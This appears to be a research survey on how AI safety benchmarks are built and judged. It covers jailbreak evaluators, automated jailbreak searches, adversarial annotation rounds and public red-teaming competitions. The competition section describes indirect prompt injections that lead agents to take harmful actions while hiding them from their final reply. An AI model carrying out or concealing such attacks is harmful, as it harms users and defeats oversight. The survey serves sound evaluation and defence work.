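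An accuracy of 70% on flagged responses is also still low. ReliableBench leaves out the other 59 requests, and if those include subtle kinds of harm, such as propaganda, a target model could do well on ReliableBench and still be weak on the harms that evaluators detect least accurately.

JudgeStressTest instead collects responses that evaluators get wrong, so that developers can test new evaluators on them. Schwinn and colleagues started from a balanced set and kept the 971 responses on which at most one of the four evaluators matched the human label, so the four evaluators' average accuracy on JudgeStressTest is at most 25%.

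A set chosen this way might contain responses that are hard for any evaluator, or only ones that expose faults in these four. Schwinn and colleagues tested this by leaving out one evaluator at a time and measuring its accuracy on the responses that the other three all got wrong. If the evaluators' mistakes were unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. For three of the four evaluators, it fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30%. When exactly one of the others was right, accuracy was 34–45%. They conclude that the difficulty carries over from one evaluator to another.

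A shared tendency to flag too much could produce the same pattern even if no response were harder than another. Suppose four evaluators each flag 75% of the balanced set at random. Each is right half the time. But if three of them are wrong about a response, it is almost certainly a harmless one that they all flagged, and the fourth has a 75% chance of flagging it too. The fourth would therefore be right about 27% of the time, and about 38% of the time when one of the other three is right. Both figures fall within the ranges Schwinn and colleagues reported. The tendency is plausible here because StrongREJECT had already rated every response in the set as harmful.

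If that is the explanation, most of the 971 responses should be harmless, and a developer could raise an evaluator's score just by making it flag fewer responses. Publishing separate scores for the harmful and harmless responses would expose this, because an evaluator that had really improved would do better on both.

Having several people label the 971 responses independently could help settle the rest. If they mostly agree, the responses are clear enough to judge and the evaluators are at fault. If they disagree much more often than they do on other responses, the set contains real borderline cases. The set may also contain unusually many wrong labels, because when a label is wrong, a correct evaluator is counted as making an error.

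The other obvious test would be to try an evaluator with a different design, such as JADES, which judges a response piece by piece. A high score for JADES on JudgeStressTest would suggest that the set mainly measures faults common to evaluators that give one overall verdict. But the comparison would need care, because the set gives any other evaluator an advantage over the four whose errors defined it. Labelling responses by coin toss would score 50%, at least twice the average of those four.

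## Jailbreak sets regenerated by automated attacks

A published list of jailbreak prompts gets easier as companies patch their models against it. One remedy is an attack program that searches for new prompts against each target model, revising them based on the model's responses. This finds more failures than a static set, but every model then faces a different test, often with a different number of attempts, so the success rates are hard to compare. As a compromise, *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposed running the search on a few small models and then giving the prompts that worked to every other model.

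### A separate search for each model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the defences. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacker model running a similar search without a human expert drew 1,315 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Claude Fable 5. At least four of five judge models confirmed each one.

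Those counts are good evidence that the failures exist, but not that Fable 5 is twice as safe. Showing that would require the same kinds and numbers of attempts on both models. The study also tested Fable 5.1, but with only half as many attack families.

Equal budgets would not eliminate the problem, because a search depends partly on luck. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran three searches, with different random seeds, against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. The success rate against Gemma 2 was 9.7% in one search and 30.6% in another. A single search could therefore have made Gemma 2 look safer than Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%) or almost as weak as Gemma 3 (33% to 35%). All three Gemma 3 results were higher than all three Gemma 4 results, but even that difference is not statistically significant. Six results can be split into two groups of three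 in 20 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10.

The number of tries can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack and with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The study that had published the requests reported 88% for its best jailbreak, using a different evaluator. Repeated sampling also gives the evaluator more chances to wrongly label a response harmful, so an attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

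Results also depend on which attacks a tester includes. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into code for one shared test, at an average of 28 minutes per attack. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

The choice of attack can reverse a ranking of models. Some attacks sample many prompts and keep the best, while others revise a prompt using the target model's replies. The sampling attacks succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 45% against GPT-4, which makes the older model look slightly safer. The revising attacks succeeded 27% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 72% against GPT-4.

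Small details of the code matter too. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions that their agents built from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% with the paper alone and 86.3% with the code as well. Two laboratories could therefore run the same attack on the same model and get success rates about 20 points apart.

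### How Jailbreak Distillation makes one test for every model

Zhang and colleagues build a benchmark in five steps:

1. They take 200 seed requests from HarmBench.
2. They run existing attacks on four small open models, the development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. The attacks rewrite each request into many candidate prompts.
3. An evaluator decides which development models each candidate jailbreaks.
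4. A selection rule picks 500 candidates.
5. Every other model gets the same 500 prompts.

The compute-intensive searches happen only while the benchmark is being built, and anyone can repeat the steps with newer models or attacks. The benchmark has two versions, one with single messages and one with whole conversations, each based on four attacks.

The simplest selection rule ranks candidate prompts by the number of development models they jailbreak and takes the top 500, breaking ties at random. This "by-success" rule can leave out a seed request if none of its prompts rank high enough. A goal-balanced rule goes through the seed requests in turn, taking the most successful remaining prompt for each, until it has 500. A combined rule takes one prompt per request and fills the remaining places by success.

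Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by three properties:

- Effectiveness is the attack success rate, averaged over the models under test.
- Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.
- Diversity has two parts. Coverage is the share of seed requests that appear in the benchmark. Versatility is the share of seed requests for which at least one prompt succeeds against a given model, averaged over models.

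They compared the new sets with static ones on ten models that had played no part in building them. These are the results for single messages:

| Set of prompts | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (static) | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| WildJailbreak (static) | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| New pool, random choice | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
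| New pool, by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| New pool, goal-balanced | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| New pool, combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

The by-success set produces the most failures, slightly more than the combined set, but it is the worst in the table at telling models apart. Its separability of 71.1% means it distinguishes 32 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, compared with 34 for HarmBench and 39 for WildJailbreak. It also leaves out 45 of the 200 seed requests.

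### Why the hardest set is not the most informative

When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, scores bunch together at the unsafe end of the scale, just as they bunch at the safe end when nearly every prompt fails. In one of the paper's checks, the eighth-safest model, Gemma 3 12B, gave harmful responses to 97.4% of the prompts, so any model ranked below it had to score between 97.4% and 100%.

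Attacks succeed about 18% of the time on HarmBench and about 82% of the time on the by-success set. In the Rasch model, an item with either success rate gives about 0.15 units of information, out of a maximum of 0.25.

Suppose two models give harmful responses to 45% and 55% of 500 prompts. Their 95% intervals are roughly 41% to 49% and 51% to 59%, which don't overlap, so the set distinguishes the two models. On a much harder set, the same odds ratio would give rates of about 79% and 85%. The intervals would then be 75% to 83% and 82% to 88%, which overlap.

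The single-message results fit this explanation well. All the sets with effectiveness between 48% and 64%, including those taken directly from three of the individual attacks, separated at least 39 of the 45 pairs. The conversation results fit it badly, since the goal-balanced set had an effectiveness of 64.0% but a separability of only 62.2%, while the combined set had a higher effectiveness (78.1%) and a higher separability (80.0%). A middling success rate allows for differences between models, but the models still have to differ on those particular prompts.

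Goal-balanced selection was 8.5 points less effective on single messages but produced six more separable pairs. It also covered every seed request and had the highest versatility. It looks like the best of the new sets for someone who wants both a broad list of failures and a usable ranking. For ranking alone, a random choice from the pool was better by one pair, as was the static WildJailbreak.

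The separability measure is rather strict. Two intervals of equal width avoid overlapping only if the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, whereas an ordinary significance test requires 1.96. The measure also doesn't take into account that both models answered the same prompts, which would allow a more sensitive comparison.

*SSP-Bench* also generates new safety prompts. Its selection rule gives most weight to items that split the models evenly, but choosing items by difficulty alone worked nearly as well. When items were chosen by difficulty alone, 93.2% of model pairs differed by more than one point, compared with 94.2% under the full rule and 85.2% under random selection.

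The starting scores probably explain the difference. The 14 models in the main results of *SSP-Bench* averaged 82% safe responses, so harder items moved their scores towards the middle of the scale. In Jailbreak Distillation, random prompts already worked 53% of the time, so harder ones moved the scores away from the middle. A developer should therefore make a saturated set harder only until the models' scores spread out.

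### Do the prompts work on other models?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the by-success set, whose prompts were found on four small models, also worked on 13 held-out models. These included OpenAI's o1, specialised medical and coding models, and larger or newer relatives of the development models. On ten of the 13, the prompts had a higher success rate than their average across the four development models.

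The paper also states that the attack success rate was above 60% on every held-out model, but its own bias check lists a rate of 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 8B trained specifically to resist jailbreaks. This shows that a defence can stop nearly all of these prompts when they were not selected to beat it, but not that it would survive a search for prompts that do.

For the bias check, Zhang and colleagues removed one family of development models at a time, rebuilt the set, and retested models from the same family:

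| Family removed | Model retested | Success rate before | After | Safety rank before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6 | 6 |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B, hardened | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5 | 4 |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8 | 8 |

If the original set had been unfair to a family, the rates should have dropped once that family no longer helped to choose the prompts. All four dropped, but by at most 1.6 points, which is close to sampling error on 500 prompts. Such small drops could also occur just because a set built with fewer development models is less effective in general. The check is reassuring about family bias, but it cannot detect a bias towards weaknesses that all four development models share, because at least two of them always helped to choose the prompts.

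They then rebuilt the set without any of its original prompts. The new ranking of the ten models had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the old one, which means four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The original set could not separate 13 of the pairs, so all four changes may have been among those.

High correlations like this can hide instability in the middle of a ranking. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different benchmarks and scoring conditions. The ranks of the seven models that averaged between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57 places, compared with at most 0.78 for the other six. This matters because a company is more likely to be choosing between two mid-ranked models than between the safest and the most dangerous.

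### The evaluator helps to choose the prompts

Jailbreak Distillation selects prompts for its benchmark from those that an evaluator classifies as successful. This favours prompts that work, but also prompts that the evaluator wrongly classifies as successful because of the responses they produce.

Suppose 600 of the pool's 6,000 candidates really jailbreak all four development models, and another 300 produce harmless responses that the evaluator always flags. All 900 get the top score. If the rule picks 500 of them at random, about 167, or a third of the benchmark, will be false alarms. A random sample of 500 from the whole pool would contain only about 25 false alarms.

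Testing on four development models protects against evaluator mistakes that are independent of each other. If an evaluator wrongly flagged 5% of responses independently, it would wrongly flag all four models' responses to a request only about six times in a million. But in the human audits, evaluators' mistakes often depended on the request and the style of the response, which four models can easily share.

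The evaluator flagged only 7% of the hardened Llama model's responses, so the prompts alone cannot be causing false alarms on a third of the set regardless of the reply. But a model that refuses plainly is easy to judge. False alarms are more likely with models that sound compliant but give useless answers, and the hardened model's result provides little evidence about those.

Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B with written instructions as the evaluator. For conversations, it matched the majority verdict of three experts on 98 of 100 examples. For single messages, they relied on the human agreement that an earlier study had reported for the same instructions. The most useful check would be for people to label responses to the final 500 prompts, since agreement can be much higher on a broader sample than on the prompts that survive selection. It would also help to select prompts with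 one evaluator and score the models with another, if the two make different mistakes.

### From small development models to current ones

The newest models in the Jailbreak Distillation study date from early 2025, and later work suggests that prompts developed on weaker models work less well against stronger ones. *AutoRISE* (2026) presents two sets of 200 prompts, each found by an automated search against particular models. The search for the standard set used four moderately resistant models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. On held-out models, this set's success rate was 17 points higher than that of the strongest of eight existing sets.

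The researchers ran a separate search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini to build a set for better-defended models. The resulting set beat existing ones by up to 16 points on such models, where the older sets mostly failed. If that figure includes results on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, part of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to them.

*SSP-Bench* provides some evidence on the other side. It compares two versions of the benchmark, one with three small open models guiding prompt generation and one with three small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The commercial models refused 77% of the candidate prompts on average and the open ones 59%, yet the two versions ranked the tested models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. However, these three models only filter out prompts that are too easy. A separate panel of open models has more influence over the final choice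 of prompts, and it was the same for both versions.

Its new prompts also separated recent models far more than the static tests did, with safety scores spanning 47.7 points instead of 14.1. Gemini 3 fell from 93.1% to 55.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 95.6% to 96.9%. The models' ranking on the new prompts was unrelated to their ranking by static average, but that average mixes refusal tests with tests for offensive language in the output. With only the refusal tests, the rank correlation was 0.67. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from averaging two different kinds of test, and the old refusal tests were still useful for ranking the models.

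### What renewal has gained so far

A regenerated set becomes static once its developers publish it. Companies can train on the prompts or block them, and the scores will rise again. But unlike with an ordinary static set, making the next version takes little human work. A few projects have measured whether the next version is any better.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) regenerates a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests and adds categories from new laws and official guidance. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), 14 models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new English prompts than on the old ones. The change varied widely by model. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from fourth place to ninth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.01. These results call for some caution because GPT-5.4-mini both wrote the new prompts and scored the responses.

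The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 on both the original and renewed versions because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters protect users of those services, but the scores don't show how the models themselves would respond. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how many harmless requests the same filters would block. Jailbreak Distillation doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests either, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

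Other designs use the results of each round to build the next. *AgenticEval* (2025) writes new tests based on a model's earlier failures, and models' scores fell consistently over successive rounds. Because the models did not change, the drop measures how much harder the tests became for them.

*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of renewal. It has 520 tasks for AI agents that operate 28 apps on a simulated phone. An attack succeeds if the phone's final state shows that the agent completed the harmful task, so the success rate doesn't depend on an evaluator's reading of a response. Within a release, an adaptive search varies how each task reaches the agent but keeps the harmful goal and the success check fixed. Between releases, the system writes new tasks based on weaknesses it has found.

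The adaptive search raised the average success rate over ten models from 69.6% to 85.9%. The lower figure allows two attempts per task and the higher one allows more, so an unknown part of the gain comes from extra tries. The search also changed the ranking:

| Model | Two attempts | With adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 63.6% |
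| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked safest before the search and fourth after it. It had completed only 49% of the benchmark's harmless tasks, so it may have looked safe because it often failed at whatever it tried. Part of the search is designed to help agents that attempt a harmful task and fail. A static test would have missed this, but the result also shows that a per-model search can measure competence as well as willingness.

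The system then wrote 50 new tasks. Qwen3.5-122B carried out 96% of them on the first run, and the nine other models carried out between 36% and 82%. When a task counts as carried out if the model did it in either of two runs, those nine averaged 67% on the 140 original attack tasks and 74% on the new ones. Eight of the nine carried out a larger share of the new tasks than of the originals, but because there are only 50 new tasks, each model's score on them has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 14 points.

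Wang and colleagues freeze each release so that every model faces the same tasks, and they carry the old tasks over into the next release. This keeps successive releases comparable, but the old tasks dilute the effect of the new ones on the average score. An average over the 140 original attack tasks and the 50 new ones would be less than two points higher than before, so readers could see that effect only if the new tasks had their own score.

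## Benchmarks that people rewrite in rounds

People can also do the searching. In human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, they write test items against a live system, and developers retrain the system before people try again. Each round has four steps:

1. Writers submit items and see at once whether the current system gets them wrong.
2. Other people check the labels, so that an unclear or mislabelled item does not count as the system's mistake.
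3. Developers set some of the confirmed items aside as a test set and add the rest to the training data.
4. They retrain the system, and the next round starts against the new version.

A test set made this way is necessarily hard for the latest system. Each round also produces an error rate, the share of attempts that fooled the system. This rate should fall as the system improves.

### Rounds against an offensive-language classifier

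Researchers have run this loop against safety evaluators since at least 2019. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a classifier of offensive messages trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. They could win up to five points, with two tries for each. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

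The workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. In a fourth round they replied to part of a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch, and the score rose to 2.89. A reply can be offensive solely because of what came before it, but the classifier had learned to judge single messages. The paper's count of individual messages suggests an even larger rise, with 77% getting past both classifiers, which would give a score of about 4.7.

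Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with less than 3% in each adversarial round. A classifier trained on the ordinary messages had an F1 of 42% on the adversarial test items, while one trained on the three adversarial rounds reached 68%.

After the rounds, the classifier's recall on ordinary Wikipedia comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, which implies about two and a half times as many false positives. This is probably because the workers wrote only offensive messages, while the harmless training examples came from friendly small talk. The rounds therefore didn't teach the classifier to pass harmless messages that look offensive. Akhi's injection detector had the same problem after training on 24 disguised attacks and no harmless lookalikes.

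### Error rates from round to round

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds against a hate-speech classifier, collecting both hateful entries it missed and harmless ones it flagged. Twenty trained annotators wrote about 10,000 hateful and harmless entries per round. From the second round on, half of the entries were copies edited as little as possible to reverse the label, for example by replacing a group of people with "the local council".

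*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the loop for natural language inference, the task of classifying a statement about a passage as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. An error counted as verified only if at least two other people confirmed the writer's label.

| Project | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Points won by writers, out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 (replies in conversation) |
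| Nie and colleagues | Verified errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Entries that fooled the classifier | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The systems are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Most of the improvement came early. The third round of *Adversarial NLI* added new kinds of text, such as news and fiction, and the rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages, the only source in the first two rounds, the rate fell to 6.92%.

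A flat error rate can mean that the system has stopped improving or that the writers have become better at fooling it. Vidgen and colleagues note that their annotators grew more skilled. But test scores suggest the system had also stopped improving, because the fourth classifier scored about one point higher than the third on the last round's test set and one point lower on the previous round's.

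Labels became less certain as the systems improved. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, people confirmed 62% of the apparent errors, but in the next two they confirmed only 49%. When a system makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are the writer's. Agreement between annotators also fell in the hate-speech project. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, dropped from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, partly because the annotators wrote more implicit abuse.

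*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the loop into a public web platform. It opened with four tasks, including hate speech and natural language inference, and its verified error rates ranged from 33% to 44%. These rates are hard to compare with those from other projects. For natural language inference, Kiela and colleagues report 33.24% on 170,294 items, nearly all of them from *Adversarial NLI*, while Nie and colleagues report 9.52% for the three *Adversarial NLI* rounds together. The two groups must have counted errors or attempts differently, so a falling rate is informative only within a project that keeps its counting rules fixed.

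### Why progress can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies whether adding rounds necessarily keeps improving a system. It assumes ideal annotators, who find every kind of item that the current system gets wrong. It also assumes that developers can train a system on any mix of items, but that the system may get up to a share *ε* of that mix wrong. After each round, the new mix gives equal weight to the original data and to the errors found in each round so far. The final answer is a majority vote of all the systems.

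Three rounds are enough for a large gain. A vote of three is wrong only where at least two systems are wrong, so the question is how much their errors can overlap:

- System 1 is wrong on at most *ε* of ordinary items.
- System 1's errors make up half of the next mix, so system 2 gets at most 2*ε* of them wrong. The two systems therefore share errors on at most 2*ε*² of ordinary items.
- The third mix has three equal parts, so system 3 gets at most 3*ε* of each part wrong. It shares errors with system 1 on at most 3*ε*² of ordinary items. System 2 may be wrong on 2*ε* of ordinary items, so systems 2 and 3 share errors on at most 6*ε*².

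The total is 11*ε*². If *ε* is 5%, the vote is wrong on at most 2.75% of ordinary items, and if *ε* is 1%, on at most 0.11%.

More rounds are not guaranteed to do much better. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any weighting, there are cases where the error stays at or above *ε*²/8. This is because a system can forget what it learned in earlier rounds. After 19 rounds, the mix has 20 equal parts, each 5% of the total. A system that is right on 95% of the mix could then be wrong on every item in one part, including items whose errors developers had fixed long before.

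This is a worst-case statement, and the two limits are far apart. With *ε* at 5%, the lower limit is 0.03%, so later rounds could still remove most of the 2.75%.

Retraining an evaluator to fix one kind of error can introduce another. Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 responses: 50 harmful stories, 50 harmless news reports about crime, and 900 others that it always judges correctly. Writers first attack it with harmful stories. After retraining, it treats any detailed account of a crime as harmful, and the writers then attack it with harmless reports.

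| Version | Latest round of training items | Stories missed | Reports wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 2 | Harmful stories | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 3 | Harmless reports | 30 | 4 | 34 |

The error rate on stories falls from 80% to 10% after the first repair, and the error rate on reports falls from 70% to 8% after the second. The total number of errors falls only from 42 to 34, although each round looks very successful on its own. The developers would see how small the total drop is only if they tested every version on the items from all rounds.

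Vidgen and colleagues saw something similar when they tested each classifier on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 items. The second classifier was right on 91% of the hateful items but only 67% of the harmless ones, where it did worse than the first. Later rounds fixed this, and the fourth classifier was right on 95% of the hateful items and 93% of the harmless ones. However, the annotators had received hints about similar weaknesses, so HateCheck was not a fully independent test.

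Wrong labels make stalling more likely. Suppose 200 of 10,000 items are labelled by coin toss, and an evaluator gets 50 of the other 9,800 wrong. It will disagree with about 100 of the random labels whatever it does, so two thirds of its 150 apparent errors are noise. If retraining fixes 40 of the 50 real errors, 100 of the remaining 110 are noise. Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that if the share of random labels is larger than *ε*, the items with those labels come to take up a substantial part of the training mix. Having other people check the items helps, but only if they reject the unclear ones.

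A hierarchical design guarantees a lower error. The organisers run three rounds, treat the majority vote as a single system, and collect that vote's errors. They use those errors to start another three rounds, do the same once more, and take a majority vote of the three votes. The error is then of order *ε*³ instead of *ε*². With *ε* at 5%, that is roughly 0.01% instead of 0.25%, ignoring constant factors. This design takes nine rounds of human work instead of three, and the rounds must run one after another because teams working separately might find the same weaknesses.

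Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simpler loop on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, an ordinary natural-language-inference dataset. They kept only items that one model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In both simulations the error levelled off above zero.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with real annotators. They wrote 550 new natural language inference items in each of 20 adversarial rounds, all based on the same ten paragraphs. For the first four rounds, models trained on ordinary items did better. By the end, the model trained on the adversarial items made 26% fewer errors on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

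These results are compatible. The theory assumes that people find every type of error in each round, but 550 items are too few to cover them all, so 20 real rounds may correspond to only a few ideal ones. Wallace and colleagues also stopped at 20 because scores on their validation sets had begun to level off. Their gain came from training a system on such items, so it is little evidence of whether the items make a fair test.

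### Are the items fair to the system they were written to fool?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue against building tests from questions that an existing system gets wrong. A new system can score high on such a test by making different mistakes from the old one, even if it makes just as many. This would give developers a reason to build systems that are different instead of better. The test also leaves out whatever the old system could already do, so it may no longer cover skills that matter in ordinary use.

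*Adversarial NLI* shows how large the effect can be. Writers tried to fool the model BERT in the first round and the generally stronger RoBERTa in the next two. Each round's score below is for a version trained on any earlier rounds, and the SNLI score is for the last of these versions. RoBERTa also had one additional training set. Guessing would score about 33% on all four tests.

| Test items | Model that writers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa |
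|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| SNLI (ordinary items) | Neither | 90.9% | 92.9% |

BERT did no better than chance on the second and third rounds, but still scored higher than RoBERTa. Ranking the two models by those items would wrongly put BERT first.

Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using a program that removes items that are easy for a chosen model. They repeated the filtering with 18 models on four datasets. The models' rankings changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and nearly every model dropped several places on the set it had helped to filter. Some of this instability was probably due to chance. On one dataset, filtering with the strongest model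 left every score at 45% or below, and the scores were so close together that a few items could change the order.

The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues found similar signs of unfairness in sets that people had written, but that evidence is weaker because only two of their models had been targets.

One remedy is to make writers fool several systems, but the systems need to differ in design. From the second round, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa trained with different random seeds, but the table shows that RoBERTa was still at a disadvantage. For Dynabench's fourth round of natural language inference, Kiela and colleagues used two different designs. Phang and colleagues also suggest using a varied group of models, but warn that this would not solve the problem of disputed labels.

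Kiela and colleagues also recommend adding ordinary items, to measure both average-case and worst-case performance. A single combined score can still be unfair. Suppose the model that the adversarial items were written to fool gets 98% of ordinary items right and none of the adversarial ones, while a second model gets 95% and 60%. The second model gets the higher combined score once adversarial items make up more than about 5% of the test, even though it is worse on ordinary items and nobody has tried to fool it. Publishing the two scores separately avoids this, and a separate set of items written to fool the second model would make the adversarial comparison fair.

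To detect forgetting, Kiela and colleagues advise testing on all earlier rounds and on good static sets. This requires access to old models. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) provided that access by having developers upload their models to the platform, which then scores them. *Dynatask* (2022) made it easier for other researchers to set up tasks on Dynabench.

The main practical objection to rewriting benchmarks in rounds is cost. An item in *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary datasets, and items become more expensive as systems improve. But Bowman and Dahl's preferred alternative, a larger and cleaner ordinary test, also becomes expensive when systems score close to 100%, because it needs many more items. By the usual formula, distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about 12 times as many items as distinguishing 80%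 from 81%, while Bowman and Dahl estimate about 100 times as many. They still see a use for adversarial testing in periodic competitions that compare how hard several systems are to fool.

### Public competitions against AI agents

Public red-teaming competitions now do much of what Bowman and Dahl proposed. Participants try to win prizes by making AI models break their rules, and the organisers count how often each model fails. Two large competitions tested AI agents on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI, with support from government institutes and the companies that make the models.

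*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long competition in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later competition, in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

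| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Judging | AI judges, with human experts for appeals | For most scenarios, a program that checks the agent's actions and an AI judge that reads its reply |
| Access to attacks | 4,700 selected for a private leaderboard | 95 public; the full set went to UK and US government institutes |

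In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order of the models stayed largely the same throughout, and most of them faced a similar number of attackers, who did not know which model they were attacking. This is good evidence that the differences between models were real, although a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes.

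The success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the 2026 competition could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. The overall success rate was 3.2% across all attempts, but 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions. The organisers of the 2025 competition also warn that OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants already had experience with other models, which may have inflated its rate.

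Judging errors could also inflate the rates. In 2025, participants had a reason to appeal when the AI judges rejected a real success but not when they accepted a false one, so appeals would tend to correct only the errors that made models look safer. The program used in 2026 reduces this risk by checking what the agent did. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 required an attack to pass both the program and the AI judge, seven used only the program, and two used only the AI judge.

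Organisers can replay successful attacks against other models, but this raises the fairness problem again. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest failure rate (2.5%), but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) as the most vulnerable. Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus, and these worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen worked on Opus. A set with more attacks found on strong models would therefore have given most models higher failure rates.

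*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which reports on another agent-security competition, with 4,277 wins in 18,422 battles, measured how much a model's score changes when the replayed set leaves out attacks that participants had found against it:

| Model | All replayed attacks | Without attacks found on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 60.8% | 40.3% |

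All three rates fell sharply, but the models stayed in the same order. The comparison is imperfect because each model's remaining attacks came from a different group of sources. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 is also no longer statistically significant, with four successes versus 11 in 150 trials each.

Once a competition ends, its results soon describe old models. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly rounds with new scenarios and the latest models. Standing leaderboards can also keep results current. *AgentRedBench* (2026) ranks entries by attack success rate on unpublished scenarios and adds new scenarios in later versions. Developers must rerun their systems before comparing scores across versions. Each team may have at most three named entries at a time, but that limit alone does not restrict how many scores a team can see and react to.

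### Extending the loop to jailbreak evaluators

The competitions tested the models and used judges only for scoring. The offensive-language and hate-speech projects are the clearest cases of full rounds against safety evaluators, in which people write examples to fool an evaluator and then retrain it. But those classifiers judged short messages, which is easier than judging long responses to jailbreaks. JudgeStressTest contains such responses, but nobody wrote them to fool an evaluator or retrained one between rounds.

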